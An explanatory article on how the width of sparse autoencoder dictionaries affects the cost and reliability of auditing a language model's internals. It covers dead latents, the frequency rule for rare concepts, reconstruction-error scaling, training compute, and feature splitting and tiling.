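# How dictionary width affects the cost of searching and auditing a model's internals

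## Sparse dictionaries and what an auditor wants from them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The SAE learns these entries, called latents, when researchers train it on recorded activity. A person or another model can then read the text that activates a latent, give the latent a short label, and search the labels. This makes SAEs attractive for auditing, which here means examining a model for things its answers may not reveal, such as a hidden goal or a readiness to deceive users.

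A dictionary's width is its number of latents, which developers fix before training. Some research dictionaries have only a few thousand latents, while one from 2024 has about 34 million. A wider dictionary has room for rarer and finer concepts, but an auditor who intends to examine every latent has more work to do.

### Why a model may hold more concepts than it has dimensions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. The length of this list is the layer's dimension. Geometrically, the vector is an arrow in a space with that many axes. The dimension is 2,048 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5,120 for Qwen3.5-27B. The Qwen Team released dictionaries for these and other models in *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

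In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and based the work on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents meaningful concepts as directions in its activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model can use more of these directions than it has dimensions, because directions in a high-dimensional space can be almost perpendicular.

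In n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. If a model stores more than n concepts, some of their directions overlap, and a readout of one concept picks up traces of others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and its uses, gives an example in which overlap still works, provided the concepts are rare. Two concepts share a single number, one stored as +1 and the other as −1. Reading positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second fails only when both are present and cancel. If each concept occurs independently on 1% of tokens, that happens on one token in 10,000, and the reading recovers about 99% of the variation in each concept. If each occurs on half of all tokens, the reading does no better than guessing the average.

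Having many dimensions also helps. The Welch bound, a formula in the survey, gives a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two directions in a set, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The limit is 0.5 for three directions in a plane and about 0.02 for a million directions in 2,048 dimensions.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into one number for each latent:

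fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Its decoder uses those numbers to rebuild the vector:

x̂ = c + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_M(x) d_M

Here M is the width and i runs from 1 to M. The vector eᵢ is the encoder direction of latent i, and the product eᵢ · x measures how far x points along it. The number bᵢ is a learned offset. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so latent i is active, or fires, only when the sum inside the brackets is above zero. The vector dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction x̂ in proportion to fᵢ(x), and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts e, b, d and c to minimise the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

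loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The sum after it is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the strength of every active latent, and λ sets its weight. Templeton and colleagues multiply each strength by the length of its decoder direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match.

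This loss does not reward a latent for matching a concept that a person could name. Using it is a bet that a short description of the activity will also tend to be intelligible.

Later designs control sparsity more directly. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large open release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents instead of their strengths. Its successor for Gemma 3, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), uses a penalty that grows as the number of active latents moves away from a chosen target. The Qwen Team's dictionaries keep the 50 or 100 strongest latents on each token and set the rest to zero.

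### Three latents in two dimensions

Shi and colleagues also work through an example with three concepts in a plane, whose directions are 120° apart. These directions make a convenient small dictionary. Let concept 1 point along (1, 0), concept 2 along (−0.5, 0.87) and concept 3 along (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose that training has found these directions exactly, that the encoder and decoder both use them, and that b and c are zero.

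| Concepts present | Activation x | Latents 1, 2, 3 | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| 1 and 2, both at strength 2 | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 |
| 1 at strength 2, 2 at strength 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |
| All three at strength 2 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

A single concept is recovered exactly, because when concept 1 occurs alone, its overlaps with directions 2 and 3 produce −1 each, and ReLU sets both to zero. When two equally strong concepts occur together, each latent fires at half its proper strength. The unequal pair is more troubling for an auditor because concept 2 is present but its latent does not fire. When all three concepts occur at equal strength, their directions cancel and the reconstruction error is zero, but no method could distinguish the result from an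 empty activation.

The miniature also shows the effect of the penalty. Four latents pointing right, left, up and down could reconstruct every point in the plane without error. But on a token with only concept 2 at strength 2, two of them must fire, at strengths 1 and 1.73, for a penalty of 2.73λ. A latent pointing along concept 2 would fire alone at strength 2, for a penalty of 2λ. As long as most tokens carry one concept, the loss is lower when the latents point along the three concept directions.

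### Measuring a dictionary

Width is the total number of latents in the dictionary, including any that never fire. The expansion factor is the width divided by the dimension of the activation vector. It is 1.5 in the miniature and 16 or 64 in the Qwen Team's release.

L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Take six tokens from the miniature, one for each single concept and one for each pair, all at strength 2. Each single-concept token activates one latent and each pair activates two, so L0 is 1.5. L0 does not measure the size of the dictionary, so *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models change during training, treats raw L0 as not comparable across widths and also gives the active share of the dictionary. At an L0 of 100, the average latent in a dictionary of 16,384 fires on about one token in 164. In a dictionary of 1,048,576 it fires on about one token in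 10,500, so an auditor needs far more text to see it fire a few times.

A latent is dead if it never fires in a large sample of text, and alive otherwise. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of ten million tokens and found that the share of dead latents rose from roughly 2% in their narrowest dictionary to 65% in their widest. That share depends partly on the sample. A latent that fires on average once in ten million tokens has a better than one-in-three chance of not firing in a sample that size, so some latents counted as dead may only be very rare. The share also depends on the training method. The Qwen Team added a loss term that reduces the number of dead latents, and it reports negligible numbers of them in almost all of its dictionaries.

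Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reconstructs. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance between the activations and their mean. In the six-token sample, the squared errors add up to 3 and the squared distances to 24, so the explained variance is 87.5%. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variation, leaving up to 35% that an auditor could not examine by reading their latents.

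Variation is also a rough guide to what matters for behaviour. To test behaviour, researchers replace x with x̂ while the model runs and measure how much its predictions worsen. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both this and explained variance for Qwen3-1.7B. Doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 had only a limited effect on explained variance, but the predictions generally improved. Shi and colleagues recount a clearer example from Braun and colleagues (2024), whose ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one direction along which the activations varied strongly. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An SAE that Braun and colleagues trained to preserve the output and the later activations had two latents around that direction.

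### Latents are not concepts

A dictionary can have 593 entries for something the model hardly uses, so its latents should not be counted as separate ideas. Lieberum and colleagues use the word "latent" to distinguish the learned directions from the features that researchers suppose make up a model's representations. They count more than 30 million learned features in their release but say that many of these likely overlap. As Shi and colleagues point out, 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features. Developers choose a dictionary's width without knowing how many concepts the model has.

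Latents may not match concepts one to one. One concept may be split across many latents (feature splitting), and a general latent may fail to activate where a more specific one activates instead (feature absorption). One latent may also mix concepts that tend to occur together.

An accurate label is evidence that a latent has a describable firing pattern, but much weaker evidence that the model itself uses the concept in the label. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept parts of an SAE at or near their random starting values and trained only the rest. On a test of how well a written label predicts when a latent fires, these restricted dictionaries scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The result does not show that training is pointless, because the restricted dictionaries were still partly trained.

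### Widths in use

The widest dictionaries here date from 2024: one for Claude 3 Sonnet has 33,554,432 latents, and Shi and colleagues cite one for OpenAI's GPT-4 with 16 million. Open releases since then have mostly been narrower. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) used 1,048,576 latents, 512 times the model's dimension, at each of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, lists a June 2026 set by David Chanin for Gemma 4, with a width of 131K.

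| Dictionaries | Model | Widths | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1M, 4M, 34M | one middle layer |
| Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma 2 | 16K to 1M | every layer of the two smaller models; 1M at three layers of each |
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 3 | 16K to 1M | every layer at 16K and 256K; 1M at four layers |
| *Qwen-Scope*, 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 32K to 128K | every layer |
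| He and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-1.7B | 16K, 65K | every layer |
| *SAE Interprets MoE*, 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1M | three layers |

These figures are for one dictionary at one place in the model, and an auditor may need many dictionaries. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used a dictionary of the narrowest Gemma Scope width, 16,384 latents, at each of 26 layers, for a total of 425,984 latents in a small model. The Qwen Team's dictionaries for Qwen3.5-27B have 81,920 latents at each of 64 layers, or 5.2 million in all.

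### Three jobs for an auditor

How much the length of that list matters depends on what the auditor wants from it. The most demanding job is to rule something out, for instance to conclude that a model has no representation of deceiving its overseers. The auditor then has to read every latent, and the labels have to be accurate enough to support that conclusion. The reading grows in proportion to the number of live latents. A narrower dictionary shortens it, but failing to find a concept is then weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the dictionary may have no latent for a concept the model holds. Templeton and colleagues describe even their own set of features as incomplete.

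Searching for a named concern takes less work. *Qwen-Scope* describes two methods. In the contrastive method, the auditor collects texts that show the concern and texts that do not, runs both sets through the encoder, and ranks the latents by the difference in their average activity. In the other, a language model labels every latent from examples, and the auditor searches the labels. Labelling takes more work as width grows. The contrastive method needs no labels, and width affects it mainly by changing whether one latent represents the concern or dozens each represent part of it.

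A candidate latent still needs interpretation. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. Steering, adding or removing a latent's direction while the model runs, can test whether the latent affects behaviour. When a Qwen model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, the Qwen Team found a strongly active Chinese-language latent, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. An auditor who already has labelled texts can instead train a probe, a simple classifier that detects the property directly from the activations, without a dictionary.

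An auditor looking for surprises can't use a probe, because they have no property to name and no texts to label. A dictionary learned without labels has its clearest advantage here, at least in principle. But McDougall and colleagues list it as an open problem whether SAEs can be used to check if a model is planning deceptively or pursuing hidden goals. The auditor needs a way to rank latents by oddness without specifying in advance what counts as odd, such as comparing their activity before and after a stage of training. A wider dictionary is more likely to have a latent for the unexpected property, but the auditor must then pick it out from a larger number of ordinary ones.

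## How wide a dictionary must be to contain a rare concept

Whether a dictionary has a latent for a given concept depends mainly on how often the concept occurs in text and how many of the dictionary's latents are alive. Templeton and colleagues measured this by looking for the same concepts in each of their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

### Live latents grow more slowly than width

The width of these dictionaries overstates the number of usable entries, because the share of dead latents rises steeply.

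| Width | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The widest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Dead latents don't reduce training compute, which rises with the total number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps.

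*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a training recipe that avoids most of this waste. Each latent's encoder and decoder start in the same direction, so the latent initially responds to the direction it writes. An added loss term trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones leave out. Up to 90% of latents died in tests without such measures, but only 7% were dead in a GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million latents trained with them, judged on ten million tokens as in the Claude study. That leaves about 15 million alive, more than in the Claude dictionary of twice the width.

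### Testing whether a concept has its own latent

To test for a concept, Templeton and colleagues give the model a short prompt that names it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and take the five latents that fire most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet writes a label for each latent, and a human rater decides whether any label specifically identifies the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to. A label about mid-twentieth-century physicists barely passes if it adds "especially Feynman" but fails if it adds "such as Feynman".

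Even a wide dictionary can lack latents for concepts the model has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the 34-million-latent dictionary. An auditor who treated a missing latent as proof of missing knowledge would have been wrong about the other 40%. The true share of boroughs with latents may be somewhat higher, since the test misses any latent that ranks below fifth or has a poor label.

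A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City. A latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state could together specify it, but an auditor who searched the labels for "New York City" would find nothing.

### The frequency rule

To find out which concepts get a latent, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with one-word names that have few other common meanings, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. The count is crude because it includes the verb "lead" along with the metal.

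Common concepts almost always had a latent and very rare ones almost never did. In between, the chance rose along an S-shaped curve. For all three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a latent was slightly below this value:

even-odds frequency ≈ 1 / number of live latents

That is about once in a million tokens for the narrowest dictionary, once in 2.7 million for the middle one and once in 12 million for the widest. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the three curves nearly coincided.

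Under the rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to contain a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. That is about 85 times as many as the widest Claude dictionary has. The total width would have to be about 1.1 billion if 7% of latents die, or about 2.9 billion if 65% die.

Even counting live latents becomes difficult at that scale. A latent that fires once in a billion tokens has a 99% chance of not firing in a ten-million-token sample, so developers would need several billion tokens to tell it from a dead one.

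### Why common concepts come first

A simple model explains why dictionaries represent common concepts before rare ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, suppose that each concept is either present or absent, and that concept i is present on a share pᵢ of tokens. Whenever a concept is present, the loss is 1 if the dictionary has no latent for it and only the sparsity penalty λ if it does. A latent for concept i therefore lowers the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so the best use of N latents is to give one to each of the N most common concepts.

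The N-th most common concept then marks the boundary. Under Zipf's law, a pattern common in language, the frequency of the N-th most common item is roughly proportional to 1/N. Templeton and colleagues speculate that this may be connected to their result.

The ordering may not hold if common concepts can take up more than one latent each. Some concepts take a range of values along a curve instead of being either present or absent, and extra latents may keep reducing the loss on them. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues where only the most common concept was of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million concepts. They do not know whether real dictionaries behave this way. The Claude results are evidence against an extreme version of this problem, at least up to 12 million live latents, because the even-odds frequency would have fallen much more slowly if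 most of the added latents had gone to common concepts.

A dictionary with enough latents for every concept can still miss the rare ones. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data, in which the correct directions were known. Each dictionary had 3,200 latents, one for each direction in the data. When some directions occurred much more often than others, two common SAE designs explained 71% of the variation but closely matched only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The best design tested in this setting recovered 43%. The artificial directions lacked the correlations and hierarchy of real concepts, so these percentages may not carry over to language models.

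For audit concerns, the rule gives an order of magnitude at best, because it comes from concepts with one-word names, and nobody can count "concealing a motive from an overseer" by searching for a word. It is also unclear whether a concept's frequency matters in the model's training data or in the dictionary's. Templeton and colleagues used similar text for both, so they could not separate the two effects. If frequency in the dictionary's training data matters, an auditor could add examples of a rare concern until it is common there, and a much narrower dictionary might then have a latent for it.

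### How reconstruction improves with width

Researchers more often measure width by its effect on reconstruction, because this requires no list of concepts. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on GPT-4 activations with exactly k latents active on each token. They fitted the unexplained share of the variation, L, to the width n and to k:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β₁ ln k + β₂ ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

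The fitted constants are α = −0.50, β₁ = 0.26, β₂ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. For a fixed k, the formula is a constant plus a term that shrinks as a power of the width n. At k = 128, it is 0.177 + 2.14 × n^−0.221.

| Active latents per token | Unexplained at width 16,384 | Unexplained at width 131,072 | Fitted floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
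| 512 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Allowing four times as many active latents reduces error about as much as making the dictionary eight times wider. Extra width also helps more when more latents are active, because the exponent on n, the dictionary width, grows with k, the number of active latents per token. However, a larger k gives an auditor more active latents to examine on every token. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error at the same k.

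A wider dictionary does not always help. In Qwen3-1.7B, He et al. replaced the outputs of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, with dictionary reconstructions. At the same target L0, dictionaries with 65K latents preserved the model's predictions less consistently across layers than dictionaries with 16K.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a similar curve to the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, choosing those with an L0 near 60. Shi and colleagues give the result as:

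unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^−0.317

Across the fitted range, from a width of 16,384 to 1,048,576, the second term falls from 0.125 to 0.033 and the total falls from 0.31 to 0.22. Lieberum and colleagues released dictionaries at seven widths in this range, each twice the last. They trained the narrowest on 4 billion tokens, the widest on 16 billion and the others on 8 billion, so the curve reflects some extra training as well as the extra width.

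Beyond that range, the formula predicts very little improvement. It gives 0.197 at 34 million latents and 0.190 at a billion. Widening the dictionary from a million latents to a billion would explain less than 3 percentage points more of the variation, but by the frequency rule it would add concepts a thousand times rarer. Rare concepts contribute almost nothing to average variation, so an auditor cannot use explained variance to check whether a dictionary contains them.

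A low reconstruction error also doesn't show that the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing latents densely in every direction, without revealing any structure.

### What the dictionary leaves unexplained

Engels and colleagues propose that an SAE's reconstruction error has three parts. The first comes from concepts that do not yet have a latent. The second comes from dense activity, such as noise or other structure that a few directions cannot describe. The SAE introduces the third by estimating the directions or strengths of its latents imperfectly. In this account, only the error from missing concepts shrinks as the dictionary gets wider.

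One test measured how much of a dictionary's reconstruction error a linear formula could predict from the original activation. The formula should do fairly well if the error consists largely of missing concepts, because those concepts are directions in the activation. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vector, depending on the dictionary, and did worse for wider ones. At a fixed L0, the part the formula could not predict stayed about the same size across widths in the middle layers of two Gemma models. In some other layers it shrank somewhat as width grew.

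The remainder also seems to contain fewer undiscovered concepts. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the two parts of one dictionary's error, the predictable part and the remainder. The SAE trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variation unexplained, compared with 59% for the remainder. Its latents also scored about 5 percentage points higher on a test of how well each latent's label predicted when it fired. These differences are modest, and Shi and colleagues add that the split depends on the choice of a linear formula, so it does not cleanly separate the three proposed parts.

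An auditor who switches to a wider dictionary will probably still get poor reconstructions of the passages that the narrower one reconstructed badly. Engels and colleagues could predict a large dictionary's error on each token fairly accurately by multiplying a small dictionary's error by a constant. Their explanation is that even a dictionary of 16,384 latents covers the most common concepts, so much of the remaining error comes from dense activity and imperfect fitting, which depend on the text and change little with width.

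The reconstruction error affects the model's behaviour. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent dictionary, and the model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a common fidelity measure, because that measure compares the harm to the model's predictions with the harm from setting the layer's activations to zero, which makes its predictions far worse.

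### Why the fitted floor is not a limit

Both fitted curves level off above zero, but these floors are extrapolated beyond the widths anyone measured, so they don't prove that some of the activity is impossible for any dictionary to capture. Gao and colleagues suggest unstructured noise as a possible cause. Consistent with that, error barely fell with width in a control experiment on purely random data. However, as Shi and colleagues stress, no one has derived the floor from the theory of superposition.

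The floor also depends on the method. In the GPT-4 formula, it falls as k rises. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries with an average of 32 active latents on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B. At their largest training budget, explained variance rose with width, from 65.3% at 16K latents to 68.1% at 32K, 70.3% at 64K and 72.0% at 128K. Their formula puts the ceiling at 76.0%, but this applies only to the sparser dictionaries. On the same layer, a 32K dictionary of another design, with about 100 active latents per token, explained 76.3%.

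Engels and colleagues also tried a slower, more thorough way of choosing the active latents without changing the decoder. It lowered the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly affected the part that a linear formula could not predict. They conclude that explaining the remaining error will require better methods, not just wider dictionaries.

### What it costs to go wider

Training a wider dictionary takes more computation per token and more tokens. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents.

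Koriagin and colleagues provide some support. They varied the number of distinct activations used to train the SAE, repeating them to hold total training constant. At the largest training budget, explained variance came within half a percentage point of its best value with 20 million distinct activations for 16K latents, 40 million for 32K, 80 million for 64K and 160 million for 128K, or about 1,200 per latent in each case. By the frequency rule, a concept with a 50% chance of having a latent would appear in the data about 1,200 times. This figure is rough because they tested only amounts that differed by factors of two and ran each setting once.

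Repeating the training data doesn't add concepts that the data lacks. If tokens were independent, a concept with frequency p would be missing from a dataset of U distinct tokens with probability (1 − p)^U. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, this probability is 85% with 160 million tokens and 28% with 1.28 billion. For that concept to appear 1,200 times, the dataset would need about 1.2 trillion tokens.

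Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew more slowly than dictionary width, roughly as the width to the power 0.65 for GPT-4. They note that this cannot continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually receive almost no training signal. They trained their 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens. A dictionary with a billion live latents would have about 65 times as many live latents as theirs. If the slower growth continued, training one such dictionary for a single layer would take about 600 billion tokens and 1,000 times the compute. If data had to grow in proportion to the latents, it would take about 2.6 trillion tokens and 4,000 times the compute.

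Improving reconstruction requires similarly large increases in compute. Gao and colleagues found that the lowest error attainable with compute C, where C is a fraction of GPT-4's training compute, follows 0.09 + 0.056 × C^−0.084. Ten times the compute reduces the error above the 0.09 floor by only about 18%, and halving that excess takes about 3,800 times the compute.

Existing collections already take a lot of compute and storage at much smaller widths. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20,000 terabytes) of activations. Most of this went to covering many layers and sites at several levels of sparsity. At the speed they report, a single dictionary with 131K latents took only about a day to train on eight of Google's TPU chips. A 2026 paper by He and colleagues, who trained on 14 GPUs, still described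 complete collections as highly resource-intensive. They covered every layer of the two smaller Qwen3 models but only layers 0 to 8 of the 8-billion-parameter one.

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than exist, even in the one layer they studied. They judged that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training Claude 3 Sonnet itself. They called this untenable and hoped for SAEs that need less compute to run or can learn rare features from less data.

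The savings reported since then are mostly in storage. Koriagin and colleagues cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64, with little loss of quality, by training repeatedly on a smaller set of activations. For 128K latents at their largest budget, storage fell from 9.5 to 1.2 tebibytes. The language model also generates fewer activations, but the SAE still processes the same total number during training, so the compute that grows with dictionary width is unchanged.

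## How one concept comes to fill many latents

Some of the latents that a wider dictionary adds divide up a concept that a narrower dictionary represented with a single latent, rather than representing new concepts. This feature splitting can give an auditor useful detail, but it can also come from the way SAEs are trained and reveal little about the model.

### Base64 and San Francisco

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes how a latent for such strings split in Anthropic's 2023 work on a small one-layer model. A dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, while a dictionary of 4,096 had one that fired on letters, one on digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text.

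The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is rarely followed by another. The digit latent matched this pattern, supporting digits as the next token much less than the letter latent did. The split also showed that the model distinguishes base64 that encodes text from other base64, which the researchers had not expected.

In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in a dictionary with a width of 1 million, two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. The latents in the wider dictionaries all had decoder directions close to that of the original. In the same region, the two wider dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes, which had no counterpart in the narrowest one. The extra width had split an old concept and added a new one. San Francisco can't be typical, because the widest dictionary has only about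 11 times as many live latents as the narrowest, and splitting every latent eleven ways would have left none for new concepts such as earthquakes.

Such a split has two possible explanations. The model may hold a cluster of similar but distinct features, which a narrow dictionary merges into one latent. "Towards Monosemanticity" (Anthropic, 2023) conjectures this, and if this is right, a wider dictionary gives a more accurate picture of the model. Alternatively, the model may hold a smaller set of general features, and the wide dictionary may give common combinations of them their own latents because this lowers its training loss. An auditor would then be reading the same few ideas many times. Both explanations may be right, for different latents.

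### What the sparsity penalty rewards

Leask and colleagues illustrate the second reading with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, can do so with only one active.

The loss is lower when a single latent represents a combination such as "blue square". Suppose that "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, both present at strength 1, and that the sparsity penalty has weight λ. Two separate latents give a penalty of 2λ. A "blue square" latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same activation alone by firing at strength 1.41, which gives a penalty of 1.41λ. Limiting the number of active latents has a similar effect, because one combined latent replaces two and allows another latent to fire on that token.

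Combinations use up latents quickly. A dictionary needs 200 latents to represent a hundred colours and a hundred shapes separately, but 10,000 to represent every colour-shape pair. Unlike a narrow dictionary, a wide one has room to give pairs their own latents, at least for the pairs that occur often.

### Two clusters and a thousand latents

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) give an example of how far the loss can depart from the structure of the data. They generated points in 100 dimensions from two clusters, whose centres lie in opposite directions from the origin, each at distance 2. Each point is its cluster's centre plus random noise of variance 1 in every dimension. More than 95% of the points can be assigned to the right cluster.

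The natural dictionary for this data has two latents, one pointing towards each centre. An SAE with two latents learns roughly this solution when λ is between 1 and 3. Makelov and colleagues compared the lowest loss such a pair can reach with the loss of an SAE with 1,000 latents. The larger SAE had a lower loss at every λ, up to the point where the ideal pair fired on fewer than 2% of the examples. The comparison assumes unlimited data, so collecting more data would not make the pair preferable.

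The noise explains much of this result. The average squared distance of a point from the overall mean is 104, of which 100 comes from the noise. Both centres lie on one line, and the variation along that line is only 5, so the two ideal latents must leave at least 99 of the 104 unexplained. Additional latents can fit some of the noise. Real activations probably have more structure, so the example proves that the loss can be lower with many latents than with the right two, but not that it usually is.

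### Why an optimal dictionary splits hierarchies

A more general argument applies to any concept that has special cases. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), Dorrell derives conditions that a dictionary must meet if no small change to it can lower the loss. For a pair of latents i and j that are each sometimes off, one of these conditions is:

−cos θᵢⱼ lies between the lowest and highest values of (fⱼ − mⱼ) / mⱼ on tokens where fᵢ = 0

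Here θᵢⱼ is the angle between the decoder directions of latents i and j, fⱼ is the strength of latent j, and mⱼ is its average strength over all tokens.

Let latent i stand for "dog" and latent j for "labrador". Every labrador is a dog, so whenever the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is off too. On those tokens the expression always equals −1, and the condition requires a cosine of exactly 1. The two latents would have to point in the same direction, so having both would be useless. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a general latent that fires whenever a more specific one does.

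Unrelated concepts don't have this problem. If latent j fires at strength 1 on the same share p of tokens whether or not latent i is on, the expression ranges from −1 to (1 − p)/p. When p is at most one half, that range includes every possible cosine.

Splitting removes the conflict by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed, so that only one fires at a time. Feature absorption removes it by keeping a "dog" latent that does not fire on labradors. In both cases the dictionary has no latent that fires on all dogs, even if the model has a general representation of dogs. Dorrell therefore argues that splitting is not evidence that a model fails to represent hierarchies.

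Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. None of the about 14 million pairs among 3,700 of its more active latents violated the condition on text like that used in training. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and in most of them, one latent fired only when a broader one did. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired almost everywhere, including wherever a certain grammatical latent fired. Latents that look like separate alternatives on ordinary English may therefore overlap when an auditor applies the dictionary to other material.

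In theory, splitting continues until each direction in which the data extends from the decoder's constant vector has its own latent. Activations along the same direction can share a latent because they differ only in strength. Dorrell's guarantee that training can't get stuck before reaching this solution needs up to N(N + 1)/2 latents for N tokens, or 50 trillion for a sample of ten million, so it describes a trend rather than any real dictionary. The theory also assumes that the best strengths can be chosen separately for every token, but an SAE has to compute them with a simple encoder. Meeting the conditions is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal.

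### Concepts that lie on a curve

A model can represent some concepts, such as years, temperatures and colours, as a curve or surface, with similar values close together. An SAE has only straight directions, so it may assign different latents to different parts of the curve or surface. Researchers call this tiling.

The circle is the simplest case, and Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs of several widths on it. With four latents pointing right, left, up and down, exactly reconstructing a point midway between two of them incurs a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty at the worst point falls to 1.08λ with eight evenly spaced latents and to 1.01λ with 24. Each addition lowers the loss by less than the one before, even though the original four latents can already express every point on the circle.

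Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for tiling in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. They first checked that these curves affect the model's predictions. When they gradually moved an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the predictions also changed gradually. They then trained SAEs of five designs on one layer and examined which latents fired along each curve.

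To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some latents for the final digit and others for the decade. A year such as 1987 might activate one latent for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. Neighbouring latents overlapped, and reconstructing a curve took many more latents than the number of dimensions it occupies. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. The dictionary preserves the shape of the curve, but no small group of latents accounts for it.

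In a simulation of tiling by Michaud and colleagues, 100 million latents covered only 3 million concepts. The result depends on α and β, where the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^−(1+α) and the loss on a concept covered by n latents falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts covered grows in proportion to the width N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because extra latents keep going to common concepts. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, a dictionary ten times wider would cover only about five times as many concepts.

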